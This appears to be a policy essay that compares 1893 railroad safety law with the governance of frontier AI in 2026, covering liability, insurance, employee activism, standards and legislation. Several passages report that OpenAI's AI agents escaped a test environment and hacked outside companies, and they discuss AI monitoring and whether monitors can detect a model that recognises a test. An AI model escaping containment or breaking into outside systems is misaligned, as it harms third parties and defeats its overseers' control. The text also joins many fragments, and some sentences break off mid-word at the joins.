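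Insurers have little experience to help them price AI risks, and one fault in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurance works best when losses are frequent and separate, as with fires, and badly for a catastrophe that has never happened, because an insurer that guessed wrong would be ruined along with its customer. All American property and casualty insurers together have only about $1 trillion in capital, which must also cover hurricanes and car accidents. Insurance would also do little for safety if insurers charged careful and careless developers about the same, as happened with workers' compensation in small factories.

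Nuclear insurance offers a partial solution. Each American reactor must be insured for $500 million, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, bringing the total available to about $16 billion. Because each owner may have to pay for another's accident, each has a reason to care how the others behave. A similar pool could give AI developers a reason to inspect one another, which the railroads lacked. But $16 billion would cover less than 0.2 percent of the loss in the example, and a pool of American companies would not include their Chinese rivals.

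The comparison with nuclear power also has limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and notes the common criticism that AI has far wider uses. An insurer can inspect a reactor at a known site, while copies of an open-weight model may be running anywhere. Compulsory insurance could still be useful for accidents costing up to several billion dollars, if insurers were willing to sell it. If they refused, the requirement would amount to a ban, and legislators should decide openly whether they want one.

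### The SAFE AI Act's liability clause

Several members of Congress want to make lawsuits easier. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers whose agents harm them. A bipartisan group of senators wants makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse those models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

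The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House released as a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the liability regime ambitious. The regime is aimed at the gap that Hawthorne identifies. If an agent broke into a stranger's computers without being asked, the stranger could sue the developer over the break-in itself, and how careful the developer had been would presumably matter less or not at all.

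Like the 1893 Act, the clause makes the claimant's case simpler. Under the Act, a brakeman no longer had to prove carelessness if the couplers did not lock. But whether an action was "unintended" is harder to settle than whether a coupler locked, and lawyers could argue over it at length. If a customer tells an agent to win a contract by any means and it steals a competitor's files, the developer might say that the agent did what the customer wanted. The clause also might not cover one of the worst kinds of harm, a terrorist using a model to design a weapon, because the terrorist intends the result.

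The draft's safety standards could come closer to the 1893 pattern than its liability clause does. Models would have to meet government standards, and in many states a court can treat the violation of a safety law as negligence, or as evidence of it, if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm. If a standard required developers to monitor every agent with access to sensitive systems, a victim would have to show that the monitoring was off, as Anthropic has admitted it was in one case, and that this caused the harm. The victim would not have to prove that a reasonable developer would have left it on. A vague standard would help much less, just as the ICC could do little with a law that required a "sufficient" number of brakes.

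Congress should explicitly state that victims can sue over violations of an AI safety law. In 1916 the Supreme Court inferred such a right from the railroad safety laws, but federal courts now seldom do this. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the proposal as a minimum that states could build on, so state courts and legislatures could also give victims more protection.

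Europe is taking a different route. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. But a revised product liability directive, which member states were due to apply from December 9, 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It also lets a court presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. This would make it easier for claimants to prove their case, but it would not help them collect damages from a developer that cannot pay.

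Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and courts would then need time to interpret them. The Supreme Court did not settle what the coupler clause meant until more than four years after the deadline for compliance. Railroads were still using the same type of coupler by then, but a frontier developer would probably replace its models several times in the same amount of time.

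## AI employees and public campaigns

More than a hundred thousand organized trainmen had joined Coffin's campaign by the time Congress passed the 1893 Act. They knew the work, suffered the injuries and could vote. No single group in frontier AI combines all three. The people who know the models best work for the developers, and most people who say AI has already harmed them have never worked for a developer.

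### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman said the break-in had led OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of several developers published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that the models' abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control them. They said each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development.

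The signatories made a modest request. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or threaten to stop work if the government refused. Unlike the brakemen who petitioned the ICC in 1889 for a law about existing equipment, the AI employees wanted somebody to start building equipment that did not yet exist.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. An employee took little risk by signing a letter the boss had also signed, so the number of names is weak evidence of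 how many would oppose their employers and better evidence that managers and staff saw the same problem. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

Jacob Coxon took a bigger risk when he resigned from Anthropic in September after four months and gave up his shares. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and dozens of members of Congress called for measures ranging from a compulsory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. Amodei called for a slowdown the same week.

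But a senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of alarmism ahead of Anthropic's planned share sale. House Republican leaders scheduled a bill on data centers and showed no sign of planning a broader one. By early December Congress had passed no law on pacing AI. The letter may have made it easier for executives to call for a slowdown, but the Hugging Face break-in came first and would probably have pushed them toward one anyway.

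### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR while METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. After they published a letter on October 8, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust and denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information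 with an outside evaluator. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that, in an internal memo, a research leader praised the three's work, denied any retaliation and agreed with their recommendations. OpenAI did not say publicly which policies they had broken or what information was involved.

The researchers gave their side in the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and in posts on X. Korbak said a manager had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and the letter also says that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the company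 to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to monitors. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed. All three denied being the source of a press leak about models that are harder to monitor.

Korbak may have broken a genuine rule while trying to do his job well, and OpenAI may have enforced it more harshly because the investigation was embarrassing. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what he shared. OpenAI has a good reason to protect its secrets, but an independent reviewer could examine the evidence in confidence. Neither side has pointed to such a review.

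The dismissals may discourage other staff even if they were justified. Evaluators depend on employees to explain which records exist and what they mean, and employees who cannot tell what is allowed will probably explain less. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Doing so would take little effort and would be useful whether or not the dismissals were justified.

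### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. In a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies argued that these laws were not enough, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

California partly fixed this in its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53. Since January 2026, a developer there may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The statute defines such a risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. If an employee sues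 and shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway.

The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate. The law does not cover contractors, or reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Coxon had worked on training models and posted his warning on X, so probably neither his job nor his warning would have qualified. Korbak's job probably qualified, but his conversations with METR would not be protected. To use the law, he would have to show that OpenAI had dismissed him for something he reported inside the company or to the government.

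A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors, protect reports to Congress, and let a wrongly dismissed employee seek reinstatement and double back pay. Congress had apparently not passed it by early December 2026. The bill would not protect warnings to the press or conversations with private evaluators, and it could not replace shares an employee gave up by resigning.

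### AI staff compared with the trainmen

Trainmen lost fingers and lives to the equipment they wanted replaced. AI researchers would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, but their work does not injure them day to day, and most of the people hurt by AI so far have worked outside the industry. Accidents also cost the brotherhoods' insurance funds money, whereas AI staff often stand to lose money if safety measures delay their company's work. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a delay reduced the company's value by a tenth. A ruinous accident would also hurt employees who own shares, but the loss from a delay is more certain and comes sooner.

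AI researchers are too few to matter much as voters. In 1892, a hundred thousand brotherhood members amounted to about 300 for each House seat. The 1,324 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* amount to about three for each seat today, and some of them are foreign citizens or work abroad.

AI employees' bargaining power comes mainly from being hard to replace. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes how the AI company Thinking Machines lost several important employees to OpenAI in a single week, including members of its founding team. The clearest use of this power was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. But the employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty to him, because a planned sale of their shares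 was also in danger. Nobody has organized a comparable threat over a safety measure.

The nearest precedent is probably Google's decision in 2018 to let a military AI contract lapse after thousands of employees protested. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter on military AI early in 2026. So AI staff will sometimes oppose their employers in public, at least to get them to refuse a particular customer.

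More often, safety researchers who disagree with their company leave. Gizmodo lists several safety leaders who have left OpenAI since 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, signed the 2026 letter as an Anthropic employee. Such moves may strengthen the more careful company, but they leave fewer people at the other to object.

AI now writes most of the leading developers' code, which probably weakens the threat of a walkout. When trainmen struck, freight stopped unless the company could find replacements. If most of an AI company's programmers walked out, the managers who stayed could keep using its models to write code. Developers still need experienced people to decide what to build and to notice when something has gone wrong. If they automate research, they will need those people less just when the signatories expect the danger to rise fastest. AI staff who want safety commitments from their employers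 therefore have a reason to bargain soon. They have no union to bargain for them, and the executives who signed their letter would be on the other side of the negotiation.

### Families, unions and local opponents

People outside the companies have won more, but mostly on other issues. The table's figure for data centers comes from Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition.

| Issue | Who campaigned | What happened |
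|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Hollywood writers and actors | Strikes in 2023 won limits on AI-written scripts and on digital copies of actors |
| Jobs | Teamsters | California's governor vetoed bills requiring a human in self-driving trucks in 2023 and 2024 |
| Children | Bereaved parents and children's groups | A 2025 California law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts |
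| Data centers | Local residents | Opposition blocked or delayed about $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025 |
| Catastrophic risk | AI safety groups and some researchers | California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 in 2025 |

The bereaved parents are the closest to the brotherhoods in that they can describe the harm from experience. Megan Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, about six weeks before Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors. But rules that protect teenagers from chatbots do nothing to stop an agent from breaking out of a test environment.

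The unions' successes also have limited reach. A screenwriters' contract binds the studios, not OpenAI. Truck drivers have an interest in keeping a person in the cab, which may make some trucks safer but has little to do with how a developer tests its next model. Residents who block a data center may slow AI development a little by limiting computing power. But they usually object to noise, water use or electricity bills, so a company can satisfy them without adding any AI safeguard, or build somewhere else.

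These groups can still help one another. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Children's advocates, musicians, unions and state officials had all opposed the moratorium, mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Their victory also left California free to pass SB 53 two months later.

### Polls and the midterm elections

Most Americans tell pollsters they favor regulating AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Pew found the same year that 50 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021. More people seem to worry about losing jobs to AI than about extinction. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 percent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, while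 YouGov found that summer that 43 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race. The questions differed, so the gap is only approximate. All these polls came before the break-ins and warnings of 2026.

Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and a voter who wants AI regulation may still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. AI companies and their investors were prepared to spend heavily on the issue. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

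The Democrats won the midterms in November, but the result can't be read as a vote for frontier AI safety, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and the campaign covered many other issues. Still, the win gave power to people who had promised to act. Representative Joe Morelle had told Solender in September that AI should be one of the party's top priorities in the next Congress. At that time, the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not yet decided whether to set up a committee on AI. The Democrats had gone further in 1892, when they put a railroad safety law in their national platform.

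## Standards and binding law for frontier AI

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026, so American developers worked under a few state laws, a European law and a growing number of voluntary standards. The railroads also had voluntary standards before a federal law, and the 1893 Act would have been hard to obey without them. If the car builders had not chosen a standard coupler shape in 1887, railroads could have spent millions on automatic couplers that did not lock together.

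### What the standards bodies have produced

The main American body is an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the office is now called CAISSI. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its tasks as helping companies write voluntary standards and signing voluntary agreements to test their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

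Most of NIST's guidance so far covers managing risks and running tests, and much of it is in draft. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on keeping models from helping people do serious harm, reached a second draft in January 2025. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST acknowledges that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge." The newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, came out on November 24, 2026. Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, such as how much further a novice gets in growing a virus.

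An outsider could use such documents to judge whether a developer ran a test properly, but the documents don't set a result that a model must achieve.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is precise enough for auditors to certify companies against it. But the certificate covers how a company manages AI, so two companies could both hold it even if one sold a much more dangerous model. European standards bodies are well behind schedule in writing technical standards for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants.

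The most detailed European document on frontier models is the Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. An inspector could check some parts quite easily, such as the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Other parts depend on whether a risk is "acceptable" under criteria the developer sets.

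The Frontier Model Forum is the closest equivalent to the Master Car Builders' Association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It has published technical reports on how its members test models and limit their dangers. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses, but the Forum has not held anything like the brake trials at Burlington.

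The car builders' brake conditions of 1888 set a maximum stopping distance. By contrast, the precise numbers in AI standards and laws mostly determine which companies a rule covers and how soon those companies must report an incident, and none of them measures how safe a model is.

Testable standards should be possible for some individual safeguards. Suppose a standard required a monitor to catch at least 99 percent of an AI agent's forbidden actions. A tester could secretly plant 300 such actions. A monitor that missed one in a hundred would have only about a 5 percent chance of catching all 300 (0.99^300), so a perfect score would be good evidence that the monitor met the standard. But the result would apply only to actions like the planted ones. It would be weak evidence about a model that had learned to recognize the test or had found a new way to cause harm.

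### Do AI developers need a common standard?

Railroads needed matching couplers because their cars had to connect. AI developers have a similar reason to agree on how models connect to other software. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to link models to outside tools and data. By the following April, OpenAI and Google had said they would adopt it. No law required them to, but a tool that works with every model is more useful to everyone. CAISI has started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which NIST says is meant to help agents work securely and with one another.

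Safety testing gives developers no such reason to agree, because most safeguards work whatever a developer's rivals do.

The need to connect to other companies' systems could still spread some safeguards. A bank might refuse to let an AI agent use its systems unless the agent keeps a record of its actions and can prove which company runs it. If enough banks did this, developers that wanted their business would have to comply. A railroad that refused cars without air pipes would have put the same kind of pressure on the cars' owners. But this would work only for safeguards that a business can check when an agent connects. A bank can't see, for example, whether the developer tested the model's ability to help someone make biological weapons.

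If several governments and hundreds of customers each demand their own test, one widely accepted test could save developers a lot of money. To be widely accepted, the test has to be available for people to read. The Trump administration finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

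The accord that six companies signed with Trump in September also leaves each company to set its own standard, and at first it had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have now agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026, and to have "minimum internal standards" for safety controls by January 31, 2027. The deadlines are useful, but the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

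Who chooses the auditor also matters. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by outside firms they select. A government tester could be more independent, depending on the government. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press story, *AP sources* (2026), that CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

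### The laws in force

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The operations in this table are the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
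|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same developers | Developers of models that may pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on new models | Similar | Test models, reduce serious risks, and protect the weights |
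| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The European duties have also been delayed. The Code of Practice was two months late, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. It did not change the starting date for general-purpose models.

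Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking the safety framework it has published. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification, so a company that fears a fine may promise less.

A $1 million fine is large enough to make a company publish a document but too small to enforce anything expensive. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. If a new model would raise that revenue by a tenth, delaying its release by 75 days would cost about $205 million, so the developer would rather pay the fine than wait. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $300 million, enough to change the decision if the company expected to be caught.

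The state laws may also miss some of the most informative incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares their definitions of an incident with those in a federal draft from June 2026. The state definitions mostly require actual harm, such as death or injury, although they cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so California might not have required a report on them. The federal draft left out the deception cases, but it did not require actual harm, which would help a regulator learn from near misses.

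### The bills in Congress

The June draft was the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LawAI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill overriding state laws, and that Trahan was motivated by the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. They introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act in July, seven weeks after the draft, which the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The bill then slowed. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

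Hashim and colleagues compare the three main proposals that existed by December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organizations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
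- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities or how much computing power and other resources go into them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Emergency orders would be exempt from the bill's 18-month wait.

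A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have the government track how well AI systems can develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Like the ICC's early casualty counts, this tracking would not depend on an agreed safety test.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026. The law would make the main requirements of the state laws national, override state laws on the same risks, and have CAISI test frontier models before release. Developers would also hire independent auditors every year. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, reviews the blueprint line by line. Khan's main complaint is that Congress could override state laws in a day, but the tests,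 definitions and qualified auditors the new system needs would take years to develop. In the meantime, developers could be under no working safety law.

Khan also finds that the government's tests would have little force. The evaluator could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released three models a year and the evaluator could finish four thorough reviews, eleven of the fifteen models would be released without one. But if no model could be released until its review was complete, an understaffed or overcautious agency could hold up harmless models for months.

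Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Dario Amodei's November plan added evaluators inside the companies, the power to stop risky training, and the required wait before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Capture means that an industry controls the rules that are supposed to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. The worry is reasonable, because the same compliance bill is a heavier burden on a smaller company. If complying cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2 percent of a company's revenue of $10 billion, but 20 percent of a revenue of $100 million. Khan compares audits and tests to a tollbooth that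 a startup reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers.

But a company can support a good rule for selfish reasons. The Vanderbilt railroads privately encouraged Coffin when they had already bought much of the equipment and other lines had not. A law that made their competitors buy it too helped them, and it also kept brakemen from losing their hands. It matters more whether newcomers can comply at a fair price. With couplers they could, because the owners of Janney's patent had waived enough of it for any foundry to make a matching coupler. An AI law would be less open to Sacks's objection if the government published its tests, paid for the first evaluation of a small developer's model, and did not let leading companies choose the evaluators. The power to stop training also doesn't seem to favor Anthropic, since Anthropic's models would be among the first it applied to.

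### State laws and preemption

OpenAI wants federal law to preempt, or override, state law. The sponsors of the June draft wanted the same, and their draft would have barred state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a July statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, another sponsor, praised the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to fifty different sets of state rules. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said that it would prefer a federal law, but that powerful AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on one.

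The Trump administration has pushed to preempt state AI laws without putting much federal regulation in their place. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements for companies.

Differences between state laws seem to be pushing some developers toward a federal one, but so far the differences are small. OpenAI describes the state laws as an emerging consensus. A developer can write one safety framework for California, use most of it in New York, and report every incident within the shortest deadline. A railroad could not have satisfied two states that required different couplers, because a car has room for only one at each end. Developers probably care more about what states might pass next,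 and a federal law that overrides state laws would protect them from that.

Federal protection from stronger state laws became less likely during 2026. None of the three main bills in December would override those laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. A developer that wants relief from state laws therefore has less reason to support these bills than it had to support the June draft.

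Railroad history supports Khan's warning about timing. The 1893 Act had no clause on whether it replaced state laws. In 1915 the Supreme Court held in *Southern Railway v. Railroad Commission of Indiana* that it did replace them, so Indiana could not fine a railroad for a car without proper handholds, even though state and federal law required much the same thing. By then the federal system had been working for years, so crews lost little. If courts had applied that ruling from 1893, Iowa's coupler deadline of January 1895 would have been void, and railroads there would have had no coupler deadline until August 1900. Congress could avoid such a gap for AI by keeping each state rule in force until the federal rule replacing it takes effect.

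### The 1893 Act and AI law compared

This table sets the main features of the 1893 Act beside the nearest equivalent in AI law or in the proposals of 2026.

| Feature | Safety Appliance Act, 1893 | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | Couplers had to lock on impact, and nobody should have to go between the cars to uncouple them | The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards, which the government would still have to write |
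| Industry-written detail, with a government fallback | The railway association had 90 days to propose a drawbar height, or the ICC would choose one | If experts had not finished an adequate Code of Practice by August 2025, the European Commission could have imposed common rules |
| Deadline | Nearly five years for couplers and brakes | New York's law starts in January 2027, and most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after passage |
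| Power to extend | The ICC could extend after a hearing, and did so twice | European officials had to ask legislators to postpone the high-risk rules |
| Penalty | $100 per violation, more than one estimate of the cost of equipping a car | Up to $1 million per violation in California, or 3 percent of worldwide revenue in Europe |
| Right to refuse noncompliant partners | A railroad could refuse cars without compatible brakes | No close equivalent, though OpenAI's blueprint would make compliance a condition of some government purchases |

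The European fallback is the closest match. It gave companies a reason to help finish the code, because the Commission might otherwise have written something they liked less. The White House accord has no such fallback, so if the six companies never agree on common standards, nobody else is responsible for setting them.

The performance standard is the weakest match. In 1893 Congress could describe the result it wanted in a few words because railroad men already knew how to achieve it. The SAFE AI Act would leave the regulator to work out what result to require and how to measure it, and the methods are still immature.

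A right to refuse would be useful for AI because developers rent much of their computing power from a few large cloud companies. A law could allow or even oblige those companies to turn away a developer that had failed a required evaluation. Some cloud companies also build frontier models and might use this power against competitors, so a regulator would have to decide whether a developer had failed, and the cloud company would only act on that decision.

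Some of the proposals go well beyond the 1893 Act. Federal attorneys could sue a railroad for hauling an unlawful car, but the government could not stop the company from building one. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and Amodei's plan would let the government stop a training run. These powers make more sense for a danger that could do irreversible harm the first time it occurs than for one that injured people every day. They also make a regulator's mistakes more harmful.

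### Effects or technology?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, argues in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* that governments should regulate a technology's effects on people rather than the technology itself. He cites railroads as one example, writing that governments did not regulate the tracks and switches, but "the effects of their usage, such as rates and worker safety."

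This is only partly true of worker safety. Congress passed the 1893 Act because of the danger to workers, but the Act regulated equipment, including couplers, handholds and the height of drawbars. In 1910 Congress had the ICC specify the dimensions of ladders. A law that regulated only effects would have charged railroads for each injury, as later liability laws did. A higher charge alone might not have made hundreds of companies change couplers together.

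Wheeler's advice works well for many uses of AI. If a company uses AI to screen job applicants, a regulator can look for discrimination in the results without knowing how the model works, and agencies that already oversee hiring or medicine can do that better than one AI office could. The advice works less well for catastrophes, because a regulator who waits to see the effect is too late to prevent it. Wheeler wrote several years before ChatGPT and thought that research on human-like AI was not advancing at an alarming pace. His case for waiting to see the effects partly depended on that judgment, which is now out of date.

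### Boilers, food and changing methods

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) compares SB 1047, the California AI bill vetoed in 2024, with early laws on steamboats, food and cars. Lindsey argues that rules for new technologies succeed only when they include technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt.

The steamboat laws fit this argument. In 1838 Congress required inspections but set no test that a boiler had to pass, and boilers went on exploding. In 1852 it added pressure limits, boiler tests and licensing for engineers. Even so, the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in 1865 after a hasty boiler repair, killing more than a thousand people. In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under one national head.

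Food and drug law changed in a similar way. The 1906 Act mainly punished false labels. In 1937 a company dissolved a drug in a poisonous liquid and sold the mixture as an "elixir" without testing it for safety, killing about a hundred people. The government could seize the product only because an elixir was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The MONITOR Act would take a similar step for AI before such a disaster, if the tests are good enough for approval to be evidence of safety.

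The railroad case fits Lindsey's argument fairly well, with one exception. The ICC had expert inspectors and national authority, but the 1893 Act provided few ways to adapt its requirements, so Congress had to correct it in 1903 and 1910. The Act still succeeded because couplers changed slowly enough for Congress to keep up.

Lindsey's best example of a rule that could not keep up with the technology is the threshold in SB 1047. The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Lindsey cites a projection that the cost of that much computing would fall from $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate, that is about 28 percent a year, so the cost would have dropped below $100 million in well under two years. After that, a developer could have exceeded the operations threshold while spending too little for the law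 to apply. The regulator could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar amount.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors avoided part of this problem. The July version defined a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations but reserved the heavier duties for the developers that had spent the most on AI over the previous three years, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A falling price per model matters less when those duties depend on a company's total AI spending. A small, efficient and dangerous model could still fall outside these thresholds, a risk California's governor raised when he vetoed SB 1047.

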